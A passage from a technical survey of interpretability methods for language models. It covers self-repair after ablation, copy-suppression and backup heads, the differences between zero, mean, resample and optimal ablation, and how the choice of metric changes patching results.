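Selecting the few neurons with the largest changes, out of thousands, makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change their contributions by small amounts that largely cancel out. The changes in the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair, and removing those neurons would not necessarily remove the repair.

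Ahmad and colleagues argue that a component of this kind is a fixed *counterweight* that also responds to the signal in the normal run. If a unit switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay level as the signal weakened and then rise, but they found straight lines. Using only the model's weights, they also compared the direction the ablated neuron writes to with the directions later units read from. The better the match, the more strongly the later unit responded, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the weights already contain the coupling, although the same measure predicted a unit's effect in the undisturbed run about equally well.

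### Copy suppression

An attention head can cancel a signal in the same way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the eighth head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit. They describe its behaviour in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".
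2. The head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's score, which makes the right continuation, "war", more likely.

To test this account, they removed everything the head does except these steps and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. On general web text, the steps explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

This explains why the negative heads suppress "Mary" less in the IOI task after a researcher ablates the name mover heads. The model no longer strongly predicts "Mary", so the negative heads attend to that name less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose after the ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. This total covers only later attention heads, so the negative heads' share of all self-repair could differ.

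The negative heads are plausibly useful on ordinary text. Removing the direct effect of the head in layer 10 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues speculate that such heads form to reduce overconfidence or to correct crude copying by earlier layers.

If repair happens because copy-suppression heads relax, the amount of repair should depend on how strongly those heads suppress the answer in the normal run. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* provides evidence for this in the Pythia models. The experiments removed a 0.5-logit contribution from the retrieval heads of each model. In Pythia-410M, the copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1, and their relaxation restored 73% of the removed contribution. In Pythia-12B, they normally lower it by only 0.2, and their relaxation restored about 10%.

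The paper's explanation is that smaller models favour the answer too strongly in their middle layers and need later heads to correct this. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, the logit difference in the four smaller models rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest models it was highest at the output. This pattern fits the explanation, but the researchers did not change the overshoot to test whether the later suppression would change with it.

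### Heads that do a job left undone

The backup name mover heads don't fit the account so far, because they copy the correct name themselves. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when the name mover heads are already copying it. Ablating the name mover heads makes the backups attend to the name more and raise its score.

McDougall and colleagues also tested what the backup heads respond to. They edited the input to later heads, removing the part of the name mover heads' output that directly raises the score of "Mary", and most backup heads hardly changed. Those heads must therefore respond to another part of that output, which the researchers did not identify.

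One general explanation of self-repair is the *iterative inference hypothesis*, which holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the final prediction and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. In Rushing and Nanda's version, an earlier component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and several later heads can do it. The first head to read the signal does the task and probably also marks it as done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains, and a later head does the task instead.

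Rushing and Nanda offer several pieces of evidence:

- **Shared ability.** The backup heads' occasional name copying on ordinary text shows that they can do the job in an intact model.
- **Shared input.** When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name mover heads read, the backups started copying names.
- **Self-repression.** They added a head's own output, multiplied by up to five, to the stream it reads from. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as the hypothesis would predict if the output marks the task as done. Other heads contributed more.

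The first observation is the most convincing because it involves no intervention. Moving the stream to the backup heads is equivalent to setting the output of every layer in between to zero, and the self-repression test adds up to five times the head's output. Both interventions may therefore create off-distribution activations.

There is also evidence against the hypothesis as a general account. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or for heads that attend to the previous token. They add that complex circuits can't easily be duplicated across layers. For example, the S-inhibition heads have to run after the duplicate token heads and before the name mover heads.

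Experiments that remove whole layers support a looser version of the idea. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, though interventions on the first layer were catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that these layers can do some of their work in either order. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that deleting any single layer after the first barely worsened a transformer's predictions.

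Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections encourage this robustness by letting training build many short paths through the network, none of them essential. They cite self-repair as support. But a model can tolerate deletions without self-repair. If 30 layers each add 0.5 to a logit, and no layer's contribution depends on the others, deleting one lowers the logit from 15 to 14.5, and the prediction will usually survive. Self-repair requires the remaining contributions, or the normalization scale, to change in response to the deletion.

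### Does training select for self-repair?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. A model trained this way benefits from having components that can take over when others are zeroed. The explanation was plausible because GPT-2 was trained with dropout.

McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect in a model trained without dropout or any method that skips layers at random, which shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair, but dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout is one reason why GPT-2 tolerates layer deletions better than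 Pythia. But GPT-2 also has fewer parameters in each layer, so deleting a layer removes less of the model.

It is unclear why training without dropout would produce backups. McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair protects a model against damage that never occurs in use, which seems a waste of parameters. They conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components, creating a *natural dropout* that favours networks with backups, but emphasise that this is untested. Testing it would require checking whether training updates break components and whether models with more of this damage develop more self-repair.

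Self-repair can occur even if training did not favour it. Copy suppression can improve predictions on ordinary text, and its weakening after an ablation then needs no separate explanation. Neither does the repair caused by normalisation, which is part of the architecture. Backup heads are the hardest to explain without training that favours repair, but even they may have been learned because they copy names on other text.

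### Spare capacity or an artefact?

Self-repair has two possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model may be redundant, with several components able to do the same job. Or ablation may put the model into an unnatural state, and some of the resulting changes happen to raise the correct token's logit.

| Test | If the model has spare capacity | If the unnatural state causes the repair |
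|---|---|---|
| Edit a component within its natural range | Compensation still occurs | Compensation mostly disappears |
| Make an equally large edit elsewhere | The same backups do not respond | The response is similar |
| Hold the normalisation scale fixed | Compensation still occurs | Compensation may shrink |
| Observe the compensating component on ordinary text | It sometimes does the same job | It has no related role |

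Normalisation best fits the view that self-repair is a side effect of ablating. It multiplies all logits by the same factor regardless of what information the ablated head carried, and its effect varies with the replacement value.

Several results show that not all compensation is of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues measured responses that appear while the edited neurons stay within their natural range. Gong and colleagues tested whether the IOI backups respond to any disturbance of similar size. They sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name mover heads in depth, in the damage their removal caused, and in how far it moved the model's output. Their method identified the backups with an AUROC of about 0.94 when the name mover heads were removed, but scored 0.40, slightly worse than chance, when the matched sets were removed. The backups thus respond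 to the loss of these particular heads. The test doesn't rule out every artefact, because Gong and colleagues didn't match the sets on how unnatural the internal activations became.

They also report that removing the name mover and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is expected if the two groups are redundant, since either can cover for the other until both are removed. But large disturbances can also compound without redundancy. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in an image-recognition model with attention and Mamba blocks. Ablating a whole group of blocks did 3.67 to 8.44 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations. Artificial disturbances of the same size, aligned across blocks in the same way, did 1.39 to 2.52 times as much. Most of the excess damage came from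 losing the blocks' content, but some came from the disturbance itself. A ratio of 1.9 is therefore weak evidence of redundancy without a similar control, although the two models are too different to compare the numbers directly.

The strongest evidence that the later responses matter comes from experiments that prevent them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes removing about 0.8 logits of retrieval contribution from each Pythia model while holding selected later heads at their normal outputs. In Pythia-1B, the ablation alone raised the logit difference by 0.23, but with the backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed, the logit difference fell by 0.82, about as much as the removed contribution. In Pythia-12B, holding the heads fixed increased the fall from 0.58 to 1.02. Because the ablations set heads to zero, these results show that the responses protect the output after an unusual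 edit, but not how often the model relies on them in normal use.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the supposed backup behaviour is a coupling already active in the normal run, rather than compensation by any component. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the edit, and all seven worked in the opposite direction to the removed signal. Their conclusion describes copy suppression well, but it doesn't rule out redundancy in the backup heads. A head that copies a name more strongly as other heads copy it less is still a backup, even if its response is linear.

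Self-repair thus includes ordinary computation that reacts to a changed input, real redundancy, and a rescaling that has nothing to do with the ablated component's role, and the same ablation result means something different in each case. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.3. If a later neuron normally cancels 0.7 of the head's contribution, 0.3 correctly measures how much the normal output depends on the head. If a backup supplies the missing 0.7 only after the ablation, the normal output depended on the head for the full 1, and 0.3 measures only the loss that remains after the backup compensates. If the difference comes from rescaling, the ablation has also made the logits of unrelated tokens larger, and 0.3 partly reflects how large the correct token's logit already was.

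## Why do zero, mean and resample ablation give different results?

Every ablation must replace the activation it removes with some value, because later layers read the residual stream whether or not a component has contributed to it. An ablation therefore partly measures the effect of the replacement. In the last section, zero, mean and resample ablation of the same head shortened the stream on different shares of tokens. The choice of replacement also affects which components appear to matter and how well a circuit seems to explain the model.

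### What each method removes, keeps and inserts

The methods differ in the value $\tilde a$ that replaces the activation in $M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a=\tilde a))$. Let $a(x)$ be the natural activation on input $x$, $D$ a reference dataset, $e(x)$ the embeddings of the input's tokens, $\varepsilon$ random noise, and $L$ a loss that is small when the model does its task well.

| Method | Replacement $\tilde a$ | Removes | Keeps | May wrongly insert |
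|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything | Nothing | A value that no input produces |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[a(x')]$ | Whatever varies within $D$ | Whatever is constant over $D$ | A blend that no input produces |
| Resample | $a(x')$, with $x'$ from $D$ | Whatever differs between $x$ and $x'$ | Whatever $x$ and $x'$ share | Details of the other input |
| Gaussian noise | $a(e(x)+\varepsilon)$ | An amount that depends on the noise | Whatever survives the noise | The effects of embeddings that belong to no word |
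| Optimal | $\arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_x[L(x;\,a=c)]$ | Whatever varies with the input | One constant, chosen to do the least harm | A constant that no input produces |

With Gaussian noise, unlike the other methods, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings and lets the earlier layers compute the activation from them, so the result depends on how those layers process the noise.

Suppose an activation $a$ is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and a later unit computes $\max(0, a-8)$, so it normally outputs 1 or 3. The table shows the unit's output after each ablation and the average squared difference from its normal output.

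| Replacement | Activation | Unit's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 1 or 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Resample, from a random input | 9 or 11 | 1 or 3 | 2 |
| Resample, from an input with the other value | 11 or 9 | 3 or 1 | 4 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Zero ablation does the most damage. It removes the difference between 9 and 11, which is the only information the activation carries about the input, and also the constant level of 10 that keeps the unit switched on. The unit then outputs 0, which never happens in a normal run. Mean ablation has a milder form of the same problem, since in a normal run the activation is never exactly 10 and the unit never outputs 2. Resample ablation uses only values that occur in normal runs, but the value is wrong half the time if it comes from a random input, and always wrong if it comes from a deliberately mismatched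 one.

The size of the zero-ablation effect also depends on an arbitrary offset in the network's activations. In a second network, the activation is −1 or 1 and the unit computes $\max(0, a+2)$, which gives the same outputs, 1 and 3, for the same inputs. Zero ablation gives an output of 2 here, a different result from the first network, while mean ablation gives 2 in both.

### The reference dataset defines the task

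Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant over the reference dataset, so the choice of dataset determines which information the experiment tests. Suppose the activation in the example is 1 on all text unrelated to the task. If half of the reference dataset is such text, the mean is 5.5 and the unit outputs 0, as it does under zero ablation. If the dataset contains only task inputs, the mean is 10 and the unit stays on.

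In the IOI task, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over three-name sentences that all need a name as the next word, so mean ablation preserves the information that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues conclude that a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zero ablation. A researcher who takes the need for a name as given and wants to know how the model picks the right one should use mean ablation.

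Whether a circuit needs a particular connection can depend on the type of ablation, as in this example from a model whose workings are known exactly. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the answer is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. One of the model's connections, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, supplies only the position of each token. The position of the third character is the same in every input, so resampling from another input leaves the connection's useful content unchanged, and the circuit does not need it. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit does need the connection.

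Both answers correctly describe the same model. Conmy and colleagues (2023), who developed an automated method for finding circuits, had earlier compared three search algorithms using the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth. All three algorithms used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues changed two of the algorithms to ablate connections rather than whole components, and scored all three against the resample-ablation circuit, which all three then recovered perfectly. An algorithm can therefore look worse than it is if its developers and evaluators chose different replacement values.

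### Scoring one circuit in many ways

The replacement value is one of six choices that, according to Miller and colleagues, define an ablation test of a circuit.

| Choice | Options include | Wang and colleagues' IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean |
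| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Specified |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted one | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

A *node* is a component, and an *edge* is the connection through which one later component reads its output. Suppose head A's output reaches both B and C, but the circuit includes only the edge from A to B. Node ablation leaves A intact because A belongs to the circuit, so C also receives A's normal output. Edge ablation gives C a replacement value while B still receives the real one. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

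Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit, whose original score was 87%, while changing one choice at a time. They plot most of the new scores without listing the values, but they report the direction of each change:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. With edges at the circuit's specified positions, the median was well above 100%, so the circuit had a larger logit difference than the model it is supposed to explain.
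- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes ($p = 0.00001$) but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions in the circuit, consistently gave lower scores.
- Scores rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences used to compute the mean.
- The circuit did better on sentences in which the repeated name comes first, as in the John and Mary example, than on those in which it comes second.

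Miller and colleagues find the result above 100% particularly concerning because edges at specified positions most closely match what Wang and colleagues claimed. They argue that Wang and colleagues would have been less confident in the circuit, and might have included different edges, if the original test had used this method.

The dataset's size matters even though a larger sample does not change what the mean is meant to represent. A mean over a few sentences still contains traces of the particular names in them, and a mean over one sentence is a resample ablation. In the example with 9 and 11, averaging over $n$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $1 + 1/n$, which is 2 for one input, 1.14 for seven, and 1.01 for a hundred. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template. The example would predict what Miller and colleagues observed, with resampling below the mean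 and larger samples above smaller ones, though other mechanisms could contribute in GPT-2.

The average also hides large differences between prompts. With the original style of test, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit that scores 87% on average may reproduce the model poorly on most sentences, because high and low scores can balance out.

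Two other circuits showed similar sensitivity. One is the Docstring circuit, which completes the names of function arguments in Python documentation in a small attention-only model. With edge ablation, it did significantly better under mean than under resample ablation, although its discoverers had used node-level resampling. Its scores also fell when Miller and colleagues tested it at the positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that much of the computation happens at other positions.

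### When resampling supplies a wrong answer

The most extreme difference appeared in a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall which sport a famous athlete plays. The answer is always football, baseball or basketball, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Miller and colleagues replaced every activation in the model with its mean and got about 33%, as expected when no information about the athlete remains. When they instead used activations from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy was 0%, because that athlete always played a different sport and the activations carried evidence for a wrong answer.

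The circuit itself also scored 0% under resample ablation. This doesn't refute the researchers who found it, because they were looking for where the model recalls the fact and hadn't claimed to find the complete circuit. But it shows that a resample score measures the circuit's ability to outweigh contrary evidence from the rest of the model, which is more than mean ablation requires. For the same reason, in the last two resampling rows of the first example, a random replacement gave an error of 2 and a deliberately contrary one gave 4.

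A contrary replacement can be useful because it produces a large, easily interpreted change when a component carries the answer. It is less suitable for measuring how much the component contributes. The error of 4 in the example comes from both removing the correct value and inserting the wrong one.

### Noise compared with real words

Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of producing the corrupted run used in activation patching. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important words. The other replaces those words with similar ones, as in the earlier example of the Colosseum and the Louvre. They found that such choices can lead to different conclusions about which components matter, and recommend replacing words.

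The main reason is that noise can push the model off-distribution. A noisy embedding of "Colosseum" usually corresponds to no word at all, and every later layer processes the result. In the running example, noise might turn an activation of 9 into 6 on one run and 13 on another. The unit would then output 0 or 5, neither of which occurs naturally. Reducing the noise could avoid this, but then the model might still recognise the word.

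Noise does have the practical advantage of needing no second prompt. Word replacement needs one with the same structure and, usually, the same number of tokens, which can be hard to construct for ordinary text. The second prompt can also be too similar to the first. Replacing the Colosseum with another building in Rome would leave "Rome" as the correct answer, so the experiment would miss the components that recall the city.

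### Separating lost information from misleading values

*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the activation carried about the current input. *Spoofing* is the extra damage from putting in a value that misleads later layers. Only deletion reflects what the component contributes, and the paper proposes optimal ablation to measure it with as little spoofing as possible.

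Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest average loss, so no other constant, including zero and the mean, can give a lower loss. Resampling from random inputs can't either, since its expected loss is an average over the losses of many constants. Any loss above the optimum must therefore come from the value a method inserts.

If the loss is the squared error in a unit's output, we can calculate it exactly for this example. Suppose a second unit reads the same activation and computes $\max(0, a-10)$, which is normally 0 or 1. For each unit separately, the table splits the error into the part that no constant replacement can avoid and the excess.

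| Method | Error for $\max(0, a-8)$ | Error for $\max(0, a-10)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 1 + 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 |
| Resample, from a random input | 1 + 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 |
| Zero | 1 + 4 | 0.25 + 0.25 |

The mean of 10 is the best constant for the unit with the threshold at 8. For the unit with the threshold at 10, the best constant is 10.5, which gives an output of 0.5, halfway between the unit's natural outputs. The mean switches that unit off, so replacing the activation with the mean does no better there than replacing it with zero. The damage a replacement causes therefore depends on the components that take it as input, as well as on its distance from natural activations.

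Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for every component or set of components tested, and the result depends on the loss. If the loss measures task performance, the search could even find a constant that helps the model more than the component's natural output does. The constant may also be off-distribution, as 10.5 is here, and a low loss doesn't mean that later layers process it by their usual mechanism.

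### The argument for resampling in causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) argue for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing a circuit and an explanation of what each part does. The researcher replaces activations with values from other inputs that should, according to the explanation, make no difference. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation with one from any other even number should leave the output unchanged. A large change in the output counts against the explanation.

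This test only makes sense with resampling, because it depends on particular inputs being interchangeable. Chan and colleagues also object more generally to ablating with constants, because zero and mean ablation take a model off-distribution in an arbitrary way and remove variation that later layers may depend on.

The unit with the threshold at 10 illustrates the point about variation. Its natural output averages 0.5, because it outputs 1 on half of the inputs. Mean ablation gives it an input of 10 every time, so it always outputs 0. Resampling preserves the average of 0.5. In general, for a nonlinear function $f$, the output on the average input differs from the average output:

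$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[a]\big) \neq \mathbb{E}\big[f(a)\big].$$

A later component that needs a certain level of activity from the ablated unit would fail under mean ablation, although the researcher meant to remove only information about the current input.

In the full method, Chan and colleagues treat every path from input to output as separate, so a component can receive different replacements along different paths. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. Resampling one component at a time takes much less compute, but it can combine activations that occur naturally on their own but not together.

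### Cases in which the choice mattered less

The choice of replacement value doesn't always change a study's conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, two automated methods ranked the model's parts by importance. Both methods use the change in a part's activation and a gradient-like signal to estimate the effect of patching that part from a corrupted prompt, without running a separate intervention for each part. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of parts for each example and defined the task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of the examples.

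They then asked whether circuits are *consistent*, meaning that different examples of a task use mostly the same parts, and *specific*, meaning that ablating a task's own circuit hurts that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific. The shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit under one ranking method and 78.4% under the other, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were specific but not consistent. The shared circuit covered only about 4% of each example's circuit, but the accuracy gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

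The main experiments used zero ablation. Li and Subramani repeated them, replacing each activation with its mean over the corrupted prompts of the task being tested. In the table, *necessity* is the extra drop in accuracy from ablating the circuit instead of a random set of similar parts, as a share of the original accuracy. EAP-IG and RelP are the two ranking methods.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
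|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The drops in accuracy under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. The main conclusions held, but some individual results changed more. For RelP neuron circuits, necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

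The agreement is less surprising for circuits that contain most of a model's MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP layers contains at least 20 of the 26 MLP layers, and a model that loses that many will probably fail under either replacement. The test also covers only two replacement values, and the researchers evaluated the same circuits with both. The choice of ranking method mattered much more. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks.

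In *Circuit Compositions*, whether zero and mean ablation gave similar results depended on the task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings and looked for circuits in individual activations. *Unary* operations change one string, for example by copying or reversing it. *Binary* operations combine two strings or remove one of them. The two ablation methods gave similar results for binary operations but not for unary ones, where patterns that were clear under mean ablation disappeared under zero ablation.

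Circuit size may explain the different results. The unary circuits keep fewer of the model's activations, so ablation replaces more of them and the replacement value has more influence. The means may also carry information about the task, because Mondorf and colleagues computed them separately for each operation. A mean over copying examples can preserve the information that the task is copying, which zero ablation removes.

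The zero-ablation and mean-ablation circuits were of comparable size but often contained different activations, including in cases where the zero-ablation circuit reproduced the full model well. The two methods therefore gave similar estimates of how much of the model an operation needs, but often disagreed about which parts it needs.

### A high score for heads that seemed irrelevant

A zero-ablation score can also favour components that the same study's method rates as unimportant. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that two Llama 3.2 models use to classify sentiment in Indonesian and four related languages. They scored each head by how strongly it supported the correct label, and compared the heads they identified with an equal number whose scores were close to zero. These comparison heads seem to push neither for nor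 against the right answer, but their activations aren't necessarily small.

They measured faithfulness as the share of the model's accuracy that remains after ablating all heads except the selected ones, and *knockout* as the share that disappears after ablating the selected heads. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The mean-ablation figures are averages over the five languages, calculated from the results for each language.

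| Selected heads | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, zero | Knockout, mean | Knockout, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 90.9% | 64.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Heads with near-zero relevance | 62.1% | 69.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit clearly outperforms the apparently irrelevant heads on both tests. Under zero ablation, those heads retain more accuracy than the circuit. In Buginese, they retain 93% and the circuit retains 59%. But ablating them reduces the model's accuracy only a little, which suggests that the model doesn't depend on them. This reversal does not occur in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the circuit has higher average scores on both tests under zero ablation.

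Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that a high zero-ablation faithfulness score can come from redundancy or from the removal of heads that interfere with the task, and they treat knockout as the more informative test. Their finding is a reason for caution about keep-only tests in particular. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the selected sets averaged about 53 of 672 heads, so a keep-only test with zero ablation removes more than 600 heads at once. The remaining heads and MLP layers then run on activations far from any that occurred in training. The faithfulness percentages also need a baseline, because guessing among three labels would retain at least about a third of the model's accuracy.

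### Is any one value the right default?

Zero ablation has the clearest interpretation. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that setting a component's output to zero is equivalent to deleting the component, since it then adds nothing to the residual stream. Zero ablation therefore directly tests whether a model can work without the component. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias. Both equivalences are useful for building a smaller model for one task, and the paper's pruning method reduced the number of parameters by up to 82.77%. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues for the suggestion that zero ablation is a gold standard, though McGrath and colleagues used resampling to measure the hydra effect.

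The argument is weaker when the claim concerns how the intact model works. A component's constant output may be essential to later layers even if it carries no information about the input, and the model never runs without it in normal use. Supporters of mean ablation prefer it because it preserves this constant output. It also requires only one run per input and doesn't push the model toward another specific answer, which matters in cases like the sports example. The drawback is that a mean can have an effect unlike that of any of the values averaged, as the unit with the threshold at 10 shows.

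Supporters of resampling accept a noisier measurement because each individual component receives a value it really takes on some input, and because the difference between the two prompts shows explicitly what information the experiment changes. Optimal ablation is the strongest attempt to isolate the information a component provides, but it uses whichever constant makes the component look least important.

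Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the circuit where the circuit settles the choice, so that a circuit described by its edges is tested by ablating edges. They think there is often no clearly correct replacement value. Researchers most often want to know which components carry the information that distinguishes one task input from another, and resampling from matched prompts is the best starting point for that question. Adding a mean ablation over the same prompts takes little extra work and helps separate the effect of losing information from the effect of inserting a wrong answer. If zero ablation then has a much larger effect than either, the component probably supplies something constant that later layers need, and the researcher has to decide whether that belongs to the task.

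## How do the metric and the direction of patching change the conclusion?

After choosing a replacement value, a researcher still has to choose a *metric* and a direction of patching, and either choice can change which components look important. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the metric reduces a change in all those scores to one number. For the direction, the researcher either puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks, or puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what recovers.

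### What each metric registers

Let $\ell(t)$ be the logit of token $t$ and $P(t)$ its probability. Let $r$ be the correct token and $r'$ the wrong token that the researcher compares it with. In the IOI task, for example, $r$ could be "Mary" and $r'$ "John".

| Metric | What it measures | What it registers | What it misses or misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-token logit | $\ell(r)$ | Any change in the correct token's score | Changes in rival tokens; it also counts a shift of all logits, which alters no prediction |
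| Logit difference | $\ell(r)-\ell(r')$ | A change in the preference between the two tokens | Anything that moves both equally or affects only other tokens |
| Probability | $P(r)$ | A gain or loss against all other tokens | Most changes when $P(r)$ is already close to 0 or 1 |
| KL divergence | Distance between the normal and edited predictions | Any change in the predictions | Whether the change has anything to do with the task |
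| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which $r$ has the highest logit | A change of the top token | Every change that leaves the top token in place |

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence compares the probabilities $P$ in the normal run with the probabilities $Q$ in the edited run over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

Suppose the correct name has a logit of 5, the wrong name has a logit of 2, and all other tokens together add as much to the softmax denominator as one token with a logit of 3. The correct name's probability is then $e^5/(e^5+e^2+e^3)$, or 0.84. The next table shows how four edits change these numbers. The other tokens' contribution is spread over so many tokens that none of them ever has the highest logit.

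| Edit | Logits: correct, wrong, others | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Remove a head that adds 1 to both names | 4, 1, 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.065 |
| Remove a head that lowers the wrong name by 1 | 5, 3, 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.028 |
| Remove a head that adds 2.5 to the correct name | 2.5, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.620 |
| Add 1 to every logit | 6, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.84 | 0 |

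The head that adds 1 to both names' logits is irrelevant when measured by logit difference but important when measured by probability. Both results are correct, because the head doesn't affect the choice between the names but helps make the model output one of them. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference for the IOI task because a head that boosts all names should not count as part of a circuit for picking the right one. Accuracy is 100% in every row, even where the model has lost most of its confidence.

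Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most when metrics disagree. Each component adds to the logits, so its contribution to the logit difference stays about the same whatever the other components do. They note, however, that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

With logit difference, damage to the model can look like recovery. A corrupted run might give the original answer a logit of 2 and the other name a logit of 5, a difference of −3. If a patch damages the model so that both names get 2, the difference rises to 0, halfway to the clean value of 3, although the patch did nothing to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

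Researchers must also choose which wrong token to compare with the correct one. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with four options and measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all four. The correct option's logit alone would not show that a component can help by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

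Answers that span several tokens cause another problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first token of such answers. If a tokenizer splits both 1250 and 1280 into "12" and a second part, their first tokens are the same, so the logit difference is zero whatever the patch does. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read numbers off bar charts, avoids this by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer.

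### When the metrics disagree in practice

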